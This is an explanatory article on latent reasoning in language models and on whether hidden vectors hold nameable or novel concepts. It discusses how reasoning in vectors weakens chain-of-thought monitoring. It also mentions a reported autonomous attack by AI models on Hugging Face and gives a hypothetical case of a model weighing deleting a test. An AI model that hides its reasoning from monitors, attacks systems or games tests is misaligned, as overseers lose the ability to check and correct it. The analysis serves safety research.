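# Latent reasoning in language models: mixtures of human concepts or genuinely new ones

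## Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Since 2024, the most capable models have worked through hard questions by writing out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which people can read, before they answer. In latent reasoning, the model does some or all of that work in vectors (long lists of numbers) that it never turns into words. Researchers disagree about what these vectors contain. They may be blends of familiar ideas, in which case naming those ideas would describe most of their content. They may also hold ideas that nobody has ever had a word for. People often make both claims together, though evidence for one need not support the other.

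### Tokens, layers and directions

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that many latent-reasoning experiments still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a list of *d* numbers learned in training. These embeddings are the rows of a table called the embedding matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, *d* is 768.

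The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. Each layer moves information between positions in the text and then does some further computation at each position. It does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds its own output to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at one position and layer is a latent state, $h^{(\ell)}$, where $\ell$ is the number of the layer. After the last layer, *L*, the model multiplies the latent state by a second table, the unembedding matrix *U*, also known as the output map. This gives one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

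$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(U h^{(L)})$$

The system picks a token according to *p*, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the whole process as a round trip from discrete symbols into a continuous space and back.

A single one of those 768 numbers usually means nothing by itself, so researchers look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input or computation that a latent state represents, such as "this passage is in French". Often a fixed vector *v* represents the feature. The state then has a larger component along *v* when the property is present, and adding a multiple of *v* to the state makes the model behave as if the property were present. In this picture, a latent state is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. This working hypothesis has held up well, though some features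 may not fit it. The arithmetic doesn't require a useful direction to match a word.

### The written chain of thought

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many consecutive steps before it has to produce a token. It can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. These notes are the model's chain of thought, and Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares them to jotting down one's working on a hard math problem. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalize the limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. In a standard transformer, this depth grows roughly with the number of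 layers, so a long enough line of reasoning has to be written out in words.

Having the chain of thought in readable text helps with oversight. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe an automated monitor that reads the chain and flags suspicious passages, so that developers can block or review what follows. The chain may even reveal things that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intent to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The chain is still an incomplete record, because the computation that produces each token is not written down.

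Reasoning in words limits how much information a model can pass from one step to the next. One choice among 50,257 tokens carries at most 15.6 bits, while a vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 12,288 bits. Most of those bits are surely not usable content, but the gap explains why reasoning in vectors is appealing. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) also argue that most words in a chain of thought are there for fluency and a few require planning, yet the model spends about the same computation on each.

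### Three ways to skip the words

The gentlest departure is Soft Thinking, from Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*. The model computes its probabilities for the next token as usual, but no one token wins. The next input is the average of all the token embeddings, each weighted by its probability:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of token *k* and $p_k$ is its probability. If the model gives "divide" a probability of 0.6, "subtract" 0.3 and "first" 0.1, the next input is $0.6\,e_{\text{divide}} + 0.3\,e_{\text{subtract}} + 0.1\,e_{\text{first}}$. In practice the method drops improbable tokens before mixing. When the reasoning phase ends, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

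Soft Thinking has the advantage of needing no training, but because the model was not trained on such blended inputs, long runs can collapse into repetition. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop the reasoning once the model's predictions have been confident for several steps in a row. With Soft Thinking, the average accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 83.84% to 86.32%.

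The mathematical argument for Soft Thinking relies on an approximation. Ideally, one would compute the probability of an answer after every possible next token and average the results. Soft Thinking averages the tokens first and runs the model once. The two calculations agree exactly only if the model responds linearly to its input. Transformers do not, so the derivation explains why the method might work but does not show that the model follows all the paths at once.

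Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, goes further and bypasses the vocabulary. It feeds the last hidden state, which is the latent state after the final layer, back into the model as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. A vector fed back this way is called a latent thought. The model first trains on full written chains of reasoning, and at each later stage latent thoughts replace one more written step, starting from the beginning. The training objective rewards latent thoughts for helping to predict the remaining text. Hao and colleagues stress that it does not reward them for encoding the sentences they replaced. This leaves the model free to represent those steps in some other way.

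*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also feeds the last hidden state back into the model, after a small extra network has transformed it. In training, one model solves the same problem both with a written chain and with latent thoughts. The objective pulls the activations of the latent version toward those of the written version at the token just before the answer. With six latent thoughts, GPT-2 solved 43.7% of the GSM8k school mathematics problems, compared with 44.1% with written reasoning, 19.1% with none, and a reported 34.1% for Coconut. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap to written reasoning was wider, at 55.6% against 61.6%. Scale may be an obstacle for these methods. Small models commonly use one table for both embedding and unembedding, whereas models above about seven billion parameters typically use two. Zhang and colleagues argue that with separate tables, a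 hidden state is a poor substitute for an input embedding, even after extensive retraining.

Looped models, or recurrent-depth models, put the repetition inside the stack. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) describes three parts: an input block, a recurrent block that the model applies *k* times with the same parameters, and an output block. The number of layers a token passes through is then

$$L_{\text{in}} + k\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{out}}$$

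Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a small model with four layers, of which the middle two run three times. The data pass through 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8 layers, although the model stores only four. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a model of this kind that needs no special reasoning data. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the model has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens and improves on reasoning benchmarks with up to 50 loops. Each loop adds to the wait for the next token.

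A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between words. Coconut and CODI can run several complete passes without writing a word. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calculates the depth of this unwritten computation by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps. For twelve-layer GPT-2 with six latent thoughts, the result is about 72 layers.

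Unlike Coconut and CODI, Soft Thinking builds each input from known tokens and weights, which could be listed. Redwood Research still does not count these blends as readable text, because a sum of embeddings has no clear analogue in natural language and such sums did not appear in the model's pre-training. Knowing the tokens and weights also does not show what the model's layers do with the blend.

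### The logit lens

To get a list out of an arbitrary latent state, researchers most often turn to the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. Normally only the final state meets the output map. The lens applies the same map at any layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}(U h^{(\ell)})$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Given "The capital of France is", the model might rank "France" near the top halfway through its layers, with "Paris" overtaking it a few layers later. The same formula works on a latent thought in Coconut, even though the model never uses it to choose a word there. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) defends this use on GPT-2 on the grounds that the model has a single table for input and output, so the scores measure how closely a latent thought resembles each token.

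The lens can return only tokens, and it ranks every token for any vector, even a random one. A sensible-looking list is therefore evidence about which words a state favors, but very weak evidence that the state contains nothing else. A refinement, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds better directions for the tokens but still returns only tokens.

### Three suspects and a nameless clue

A detective halfway through a case might suspect the butler, the nephew and the gardener, and if asked would put the odds at 50, 30 and 20 percent. Her state of mind is a mixture, meaning it holds several hypotheses at once, each with a weight. Each hypothesis is also nameable, because a competent person already understands the word or short phrase for it. A list of the names would leave out details such as why she suspects the nephew, but a colleague could use it to check the three alibis.

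Now suppose that over twenty years of visiting crime scenes, the detective has learned to react to a kind of clue that has no name and can't be described as a short combination of familiar clues, such as a forced lock or a misplaced chair. When it is present, her suspicions shift, and she is usually right. This would be a novel concept, and it wouldn't appear on a card listing her suspects, however many names the card could hold.

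She might hesitate between three people for ordinary reasons, without having the nameless clue, or she might have that clue and be certain of the butler because of it alone.

The research literature mostly calls a mixture of concepts a "superposition." Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define it as a latent state that encodes, in token space, a distribution over several candidate continuations. This definition assumes that the parts of the mixture already have names. Other papers don't clearly separate mixtures from new concepts. Hao and colleagues propose that a latent thought can encode several alternative next steps, and also that a model might learn better representations of reasoning steps than human language offers. Zhang and colleagues call their weighted average a "concept token" and suggest that it can represent "more abstract concepts that don't map cleanly to a single word." But many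 human concepts take three or four words to express, so a concept that doesn't fit a single word isn't necessarily one that people lack.

A latent state that mixes human concepts is easier to oversee than one that uses a new concept. If the state amounts to "probably fix the bug, possibly delete the test", a reader or an automated monitor can object to the second item and check whether the model goes on to do it. A feature with no human name can't be read this way. Engineers can still record when its direction is active, or remove it and see what changes, but these are experiments, and someone has to suspect the feature before running them.

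### Astra

Until 2026 this was largely confined to small research models. On September 1, the technology publication *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra used recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim recounts. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network noted that when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July, reading their chains of thought had been one of the only ways to work out what happened. Several experts worried less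 about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny the recurrence. He replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Astral Codex Ten spells out the argument with invented figures: if GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra's loops bring it to 180, Astra is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 180-layer model, and nobody objected when earlier models added layers. This seems right about the amount of computation, and it distinguishes Astra from a model that reasons for thousands of layers without producing words. But Redwood Research estimates that even doubling depth through looping equals years of growth under the older approach. Depth also limits only how much reasoning can happen between words, not whether that reasoning uses concepts humans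 have named.

Later reports are less reassuring about monitoring, but they don't settle how much the loops contribute to the problem. In the September 6 essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this line alongside the observation that Astra can do much more than its predecessor without written reasoning. Redwood Research judges the cause unclear but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. On November 10, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and that simply getting better at predicting text does too. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they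 grow more intelligent. On December 5, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

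## Mixtures of nameable hypotheses and what a list of them loses

A colleague could learn the detective's odds on her three suspects by asking her, but the weights in a latent state have to be recovered from a vector, so the definition of a mixture needs more care here. Take nameable candidates $c_1, \dots, c_K$ and nonnegative weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ that add up to one. A latent state *h* is a mixture of these candidates if at least two of the weights are well above zero and one fixed rule recovers the weights from *h* for every problem. The rule must be fixed because anyone free to invent a new one for each vector could read any odds into it.

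Rizvi-Martel and colleagues define superposition as a distribution over candidate continuations "in token space" and apply the definition to one position and layer at a time. A state can therefore be a mixture at layer 3 and have settled on a single continuation by layer 12. They also separate mixtures by origin. In forced superposition, the input itself is a weighted average of token embeddings. Soft Thinking uses the model's own next-token probabilities as the weights, but an experimenter can also pick them by hand. Learned superposition develops during training, when a task rewards a latent-thought model for exploring several paths in parallel. Training sets the weights in this case, so researchers have to find them.

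This definition admits only parts that have names, so a search based on it cannot find a nameless one. If a search finds no mixture, the state may still encode something other than a spread over tokens. Tokens are also an awkward unit for hypotheses. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues observe that a blend of "(" and "{" is uncertainty about punctuation, and that useful parallel exploration would probably have to range over whole strategies. Strategies such as "argue by induction" and "look for a counterexample" can be named, but they are not single tokens.

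Under a looser definition, almost any vector can count as a mixture. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) first defines a latent token as any weighted sum of token embeddings, with no limit on the weights. In a model with 768 dimensions, weighted sums of any 768 linearly independent embeddings can produce every possible vector, if some weights may be negative or very large. Deng and colleagues point out that a small number of directions dominate real embedding tables, and their method later requires non-negative weights that add up to one. This restricts which vectors qualify, but it still doesn't make the list unique, because with 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, different sets of weights can add up to the same vector.

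### Keeping the weights

How would a model behave if it treated a blend as a blend? Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, builds an input that is half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asks for its color in one word. A model that kept the weights would give red a probability of 50%, and green and blue 25% each. (Pretrained models mostly fail this.) For a blend of two components, A with weight *w* and B with weight 1 − *w*, Backour also measures the weight that survives in the resulting state *h*(*w*):

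$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\langle h(w) - h(0),\; h(1) - h(0)\rangle}{\lVert h(1) - h(0)\rVert^2}$$

This is how far *h*(*w*) lies along the line from pure B to pure A, as a fraction of the distance between them. If the model preserves the mixture exactly, then $\alpha(w) = w$ for every *w*. The measure ignores anything in *h*(*w*) that lies off the line.

Even perfect preservation would not make the model average its predictions. The output map turns a blend of final states into the same blend of scores, but softmax then exponentiates the scores, so the probabilities multiply instead of adding:

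$$q_w(y) \propto q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}$$

Suppose a state gives equal weight to two theories of a murder. If the butler did it, the weapon was a knife (79%), a rope (20%) or poison (1%). If the cook did it, the weapon was poison (79%), a rope (20%) or a knife (1%). Ordinary averaging puts the knife and the poison at 40% each and the rope at 20%. Backour's formula makes the rope most likely, at 53%, with about 24% for each of the others. Two ordinary theories are enough to produce this result, though an observer who saw the rope ranked first might suspect that the model had a third.

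### Other things called superposition

Most papers call a mixture a "superposition", but in research on the insides of networks the word usually means feature superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works as long as only a few features are active at a time. A state can use overlapping directions and still encode one answer with high confidence, but the overlap can make it look like a mixture. If the directions for "butler" and "baker" have a cosine similarity of 0.2, a state that is purely "butler" will measure a fifth as strongly along the "baker" direction as along the "butler" direction, even though "baker" is not one of the hypotheses it represents.

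A red ball activates one direction for red and another for round. Both are true of the ball, so they don't compete as the butler and the nephew do. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) calls this composition and shows that it competes with feature superposition for the same representational space. Four on-off neurons can distinguish sixteen colored shapes if each shape gets its own arbitrary pattern, but then no neuron stands for red. Separate neurons for colors and shapes are easier to understand, but the network needs more of them.

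A list of names with equal weights can mean "red and round" or "red or round, hard to tell", and the list doesn't show which. The best-known theoretical result about mixtures has elements of both. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) study a puzzle made of points joined by one-way links, in which the model must find which of two points can be reached from a given start. They prove that a two-layer transformer can solve it in *D* latent thoughts, where *D* is the largest number of links separating two points. For fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps, the best known result is on the order of *n*² steps for *n* points. In the proof, each latent thought is a normalized sum of the embeddings of all the points reached so far. All of those points are reachable, so the sum is closer to a list of facts than to a set of weighted guesses. It becomes a mixture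 of hypotheses if one reads each point as a candidate for the route to the target. The proof also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other, which makes the list exactly recoverable but requires at least as many dimensions as tokens.

Zhu and colleagues liken latent thoughts to superposition in quantum mechanics and written tokens to "collapsed states". Deng and colleagues add a wavefunction and a final "discrete linguistic eigenstate". Little of the physics applies to latent states. Measuring a quantum system generally disturbs it, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, whereas a latent state is a list of ordinary numbers that engineers can copy and inspect freely. Describing *n* two-state quantum particles can take 2ⁿ numbers, but a latent state has *d* numbers, however many hypotheses it holds. The efficiency gain that Zhu and colleagues prove comes from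 adding vectors, which needs no quantum effects.

### What a short list drops

Say the inquiry widens to five suspects: the butler at 0.5, the nephew at 0.2, the gardener at 0.15, the cook at 0.1 and the doctor at 0.05. Entropy measures how uncertain this leaves the detective, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

$$H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}$$

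Five equally likely suspects would come to 2.32 bits. Now she writes down only the top three. They hold 85% of the weight, and after rescaling so that they add up to one, they stand at about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18. A standard measure of how far a distribution *q* lies from the original *w* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(q \,\|\, w) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{w_i} = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.85} \approx 0.23 \text{ bits}$$

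That seems a small loss for dropping two names out of five. Leaving out the weights loses more. A reader would have to treat the names on a bare list as equally likely, which puts a list of the top three 0.43 bits from the original and a list of all five 0.42 bits from it. In this case, the odds on three suspects are therefore a better summary than the names of all five.

The direction of the comparison also matters. $D(w \,\|\, q)$ measures how badly the short list does when the original odds are right. It is infinite here because the list gives the cook no chance of being guilty, while the original odds give her a 10% chance. This may be the more relevant number for someone monitoring a model. If the state amounts to "fix the bug" with a few percent of "delete the test", a short list omits "delete the test", which is the entry the monitor needs to catch.

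### The butler with the knife

A list of words can lose information however long it is, because it doesn't record which words go together. Suppose a state gives half its weight to "the butler with the knife" and half to "the cook with the poison". The list for this state is butler 50%, cook 50%, knife 50%, poison 50%. A state split evenly between the butler with the poison and the cook with the knife gives the same list. A reader who has only the list must treat all four pairings as equally likely, which leaves two bits of uncertainty instead of the one bit in the original state.

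Psychologists and neuroscientists call this the binding problem. A list of pairs solves it here, and because "butler with knife" is an ordinary phrase, the lost information was nameable. But the logit lens returns single tokens, so the list it produces loses the pairings.

The network's encoding determines whether the vector contains the pairing at all. In Olah's example, a network with one neuron for every combination of color and shape can represent a red circle together with a blue square. If the network instead has separate neurons for colors and shapes, the same scene activates the red, blue, circle and square neurons, and the vector doesn't show which color goes with which shape.

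A network could also record which person goes with which weapon by attaching one arbitrary marker to both "butler" and "knife" and another to both "cook" and "poison". *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses such markers, known as ID vectors, and warns that they can show up as "features" with no interpretation in terms of a system's inputs, processing or outputs. A researcher would find no word for such a feature, but it would be poor evidence of a new idea because it would only record which items go together.

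### Twenty questions

Suppose the detective now has twenty yes/no questions about the case, such as whether the window was open and whether the will is genuine. If the answers can occur in any combination, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible accounts of the evening. A full list would give each account its own line and weight, and reading it aloud at one line per second would take about twelve days. A state that encoded these weights would be a mixture of hypotheses that can each be stated in plain English, but there would be far too many to list.

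If the answers are statistically independent, meaning that learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the others, twenty probabilities determine the whole table. This is why composition appeals to Olah. Researchers can understand a representation through its separate features, whose number grows far more slowly than the number of their combinations. But if the dog barks mainly when the window is open, the twenty probabilities mislead in the same way as the list of murderers and weapons. In the worst case, the full table needs 1,048,575 separate weights.

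No vector of the size discussed so far could store that many unrelated weights. GPT-2's 12,288 bits come to about one for every 85 lines of the table. A state that represents odds over all twenty questions must compress them into regularities from which the individual weights follow. "The dog barks when the window is open" is a regularity with a short description in English. Others may not have one, even if every outcome in the table can be named.

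### The bandwidth argument

The gap in size between tokens and vectors is also the starting point of a popular argument that latent thoughts go beyond language. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. A token carries at most about 17 bits.
2. A latent state carries far more.
3. So a model that feeds latent states back to itself passes on content that no token could carry.
4. So latent states hold content that words cannot express.

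AI 2027, a widely read scenario of AI development from April 2025, gives the best-known version of this argument. It calculates that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries 16.6 bits, while a vector of several thousand numbers could transmit "over 1,000 times more information", and adds that people would probably find such vectors hard to interpret. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates a ratio of about 2,700, based on roughly 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a vector.

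A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size, as *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates. Actual text carries much less because grammar and meaning rule out most sequences. In theory, 7 to 17 tokens could hold everything a model had to remember in that paper's benchmark. In practice, the model needed about 20 tokens of plain language for each item, and a code that cut this to about 10.5 was less reliable to decode. So the first premise, if anything, overstates how much information words carry. It needs the qualification, included in AI 2027, that later steps can also look up stored activations from earlier positions. The token is still the only route from the late layers back to the early ones.

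The second premise is shakier, because the usual figures count storage. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for the capacity of *m* vectors:

$$C_{\text{latent}}(m) = m\, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

Here $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of coordinates that effectively carry information and *B* is the number of values the model can distinguish in each. The figure of 12,288 bits for GPT-2 assumes that all 768 coordinates count and each has 65,536 distinguishable values. If only 100 count and each has 16 values, the vector holds 400 bits, or about 24 tokens' worth. Even this assumes that every combination of values can occur. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the information in the hidden states of a small Llama model over 262,144 sentences. At each layer, the estimate grew with the length of the text and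 then leveled off, which suggests a fixed limit on what a layer carries. That limit could still be far above the 17 bits of a single token, so a weaker form of the premise is probably still true.

If both premises are true, the third step follows, but only for a single step of reasoning. The comparison in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* is explicitly limited to equal numbers of positions. Text can always run longer, and each extra token multiplies the number of possible sequences by the size of the vocabulary. About 790 GPT-2 tokens, a page or two, have as much raw capacity as one full vector of 12,288 bits. Writing out a vector's digits would not explain it, though, and the capacity count is irrelevant to whether an explanation exists.

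The argument fails at its fourth step, because everything a vector carries beyond one token could be nameable. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a model that settles on a word discards a distribution over plausible next steps, or a real ambiguity about which is right. *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives a similar list: the alternatives, their relative probabilities, the salience of parts of the context, and uncertainty. People have words for all of these things, which could take up any amount of space. Storing a probability for every token in GPT-2's vocabulary at 16 bits each would take 804,112 bits, about 65 times what the vector can hold, so odds on familiar words alone could fill a model's latent thoughts.

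Some of the surplus may be worthless. In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) take the fourth step, inferring from the larger capacity of vectors that latent states can encode "richer non-linguistic computational features". They concede that the states may also encode noise, spurious correlations, or representations that have drifted from what the model learned from language. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a forum post, concludes more cautiously that most such vectors may have no "compact and faithful natural-language encoding". ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors.) The post may well be right, but the table for twenty questions might have no compact encoding either.

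In practice, too, a model's bandwidth doesn't determine whether it reasons in words. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, by a writer with no formal training in computer science, proposes that a model write many English tokens in each pass. Sixty tokens would carry up to about 1,000 bits. The writer admits that the proposal doesn't solve the problem of generating many tokens at once. Choosing them separately could mix details from different hypotheses and give the butler the poison. A new concept, by contrast, may need very little bandwidth. The detective's nameless clue takes only one bit, because it is either present or absent.

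The best reply in defense of the conclusion appeals to what training favors rather than to the bit count. Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, argues that embeddings are strictly more expressive than words, since they can designate everything words can, as well as things, such as images, that words and phrases cannot capture. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* considers the objection that tokens may already divide the vector space into the bins people care about, so that nothing useful is lost. Paraphrasing Drexler, it answers that it would be strange if tokens for "mouth noises" were the optimal language for machines that can use vectors. A latent thought only has to help produce the right answer, so it need not suit human mouths, ears and memories as words did. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who found little sign of mixtures in most of the models they tested,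 likewise suggest that the advantage of latent reasoning may be the flexibility to use intermediate computations that correspond to no token.

This argument is much better, but it gives a reason to expect new concepts, not evidence of them. Greater expressive power means that a model could represent things words can't, and training may or may not make use of that. Detail that words can't capture also need not involve a new concept. A photograph of a face holds more than any paragraph could convey, yet people need no new ideas to recognize the face. Drexler even expected a machine language of this sort to make AI systems easier to interpret. Today's language models also learn from human text and have to produce human text at the end. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that a model whose concepts were far from human ones would have the extra burden of translating them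 back. On this account, whether training produces such concepts anyway depends on how well human abstractions already serve intelligent thought.

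## What it would mean for a concept to have no human counterpart

Researchers have to decide what would count as a concept that people lack before they can check whether training produces any. "No human counterpart" could mean that English has no word for the concept, which is common and harmless, or that no person could ever grasp it, which would be extraordinary.

### Degrees of novelty

Between those extremes, a feature can be foreign to people by degrees:

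- **No single word.** The Dutch "gezelligheid" means a sense of warmth and coziness, often among friends. English has no one word for it, but a phrase does most of the job.
- **No short phrase.** People can explain the concept, but only in a paragraph or a book. Soccer's offside rule would be like this for someone who had never seen a ball game.
- **No usable description, but learnable from examples.** The detective can't say what her nameless clue is, but a trainee who visited enough crime scenes with her might start to notice it too.
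- **Not learnable by people at all.** However many examples people study, they do no better than chance on new ones. Whatever makes certain meaningless strings of characters defeat a chatbot's safety training might be like this.

If a concept has no single word for it, a list of names can still include it as a short phrase. A concept is new only when no short phrase describes it.

To place a feature on this scale, researchers need to test whether a person understands it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test as part of a plan to have a model teach people about itself in conversation. It defines a machine concept as a property whose value, for any input or input-output pair, depends on some function of the machine. A person who has studied the concept predicts its value on new inputs, and the researchers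 compare these predictions with the true values.

This definition covers far more than novel concepts. Kim and colleagues' examples include "neuron 1383 fires" and an imaginary "superhuman chess strategy concept 37", but also "the machine refuses to answer", which anyone understands. They admit that the border with human concepts is blurred. For example, when a model grades the quality of an answer, the standard it uses for "good" comes partly from the people who trained it and wrote the prompt.

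Their test does make the degrees measurable. Let $A_P(D)$ be the accuracy with which people from a population *P* predict a feature on new inputs after reading a description *D*. The feature is nameable within *n* words if at least one description of that length, written in a vocabulary *V*, gets them to a required accuracy τ:

$$\max_{D \in V^{\le n}} A_P(D) \ge \tau$$

When *n* is 1, the description is a single word; when it is 5, a short phrase; and when it is 500, a page of explanation. To test whether people can learn the feature without a description, researchers would give them labeled examples. About half of the test inputs should have the feature, because if only 1% had it, people could score 99% by always answering no.

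Every symbol in the formula stands for a choice, and changing one can move a feature along the scale. A claim that humans have no concept for something must therefore specify which humans, which words they have, and how long a description can be. A chess grandmaster may be able to learn a concept from a machine that a beginner never could. Before someone coined "doomscroll", expressing the idea took a phrase. A concept that takes eight words to describe is novel if the limit is five words, but ordinary if it is ten.

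One good phrase is enough to show that a feature can be named. Showing that no phrase fits would mean trying them all, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word strings, far too many to test, so any claim that a feature is new remains provisional.

### The vocabulary argument

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, make the best-known case that existing words are not enough. It runs roughly as follows:

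1. People and machines divide up the world differently. Some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and even those that look shared turn out to differ on close inspection.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine are therefore problems of communication.
3. Communication needs words at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" tells a listener next to nothing.
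4. Familiar words for machine concepts mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and the label invites people to assume that it matches the human notion.
5. Long descriptions are clumsy and don't combine. English speakers can make "houseboat" and "courthouse" out of "house", but not out of a paragraph explaining what a house is.
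6. So people need to coin new words for machine concepts, and to teach machines new words for human ones.

Hewitt and colleagues state the first step as a premise, and much depends on it. They illustrate it with the 37th move that AlphaGo, a Go program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may have come from a general concept that people lacked. That is possible, but a move can surprise experts without coming from a new concept.

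In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. distinguishes implicit concepts, which change which of the available moves a player considers first, from explicit concepts, which make new kinds of move available. AlphaGo's network assigns probabilities to the legal moves, and Asvin G. takes its superhuman play to show how effective such ranking alone can be. Better weights on familiar considerations might have been enough to produce move 37. The ranking could also depend on a pattern that nobody has named, but we can't tell which from the move alone.

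The fifth step includes a large concession in response to the objection that people already have all the words they need. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, though it could be long and cumbersome. They argue that without a concise word, people can't easily refer to the concept or build on it. This is a good reason to coin words, and other researchers have since done so for models. But it only supports the claim that some machine concepts have no short phrase, which is weaker than what the title suggests.

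### Grue

A concept can be very strange without being novel. The standard example is "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and was not. Suppose the time is the start of 2030. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but someone who expects emeralds first examined in 2030 to be grue expects them to be blue.

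Nobody sorts stones by whether they are grue, but one sentence of plain English can define the concept, and a reader can apply it at once. A model that used grue would have a bizarre concept, but one that people can describe.

Goodman's example also shows why a concept can be new only relative to a vocabulary. "Bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and means "blue if examined before 2030, and otherwise green". Someone raised on "grue" and "bleen" would define green as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen". The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meaning makes one pair of words basic and the other compound. A network could likewise store grue along a single direction and represent green only by combining two. A researcher who judged novelty by counting directions would then mistake green for the new concept.

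Grue also illustrates a weakness in testing by prediction. Before 2030, a person who thought "grue" meant green would get every test emerald right. People can pass the test with the wrong concept if all the test inputs resemble the examples they learned from, so a careful experimenter would include unusual inputs.

Goodman's own solution was that people prefer "entrenched" predicates, the ones they have often used in past predictions. Human writing contains many generalizations about green things and almost none about grue ones. A model trained on it presumably acquires some of the same preferences.

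### Counting bridges

Many scientific ideas were new when introduced but could be defined in existing words. Asvin G. gives the example of Königsberg, where seven bridges joined four pieces of land and people wondered whether a walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Trying routes didn't settle the question, because each failure ruled out only that route. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land also has to leave it, so every piece except the start and the finish needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces had an odd number, so no such walk was possible.

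Mathematicians now call the number of bridges at a piece of land the degree of a vertex. Asvin G. considers this an explicit concept because it replaced the search for routes with a count. However, it was never novel by the prediction test. "The number of bridges touching this piece of land" is a short phrase that anyone in Königsberg could have applied, though they had no reason to count.

A concept can be a real discovery and still be easy to express, so reading a latent state as a list of familiar concepts can miss a new one built from them. For example, a monitor could find "bridge", "land", "count" and "odd" in a latent thought without detecting how they combine into Euler's argument about the Königsberg bridges.

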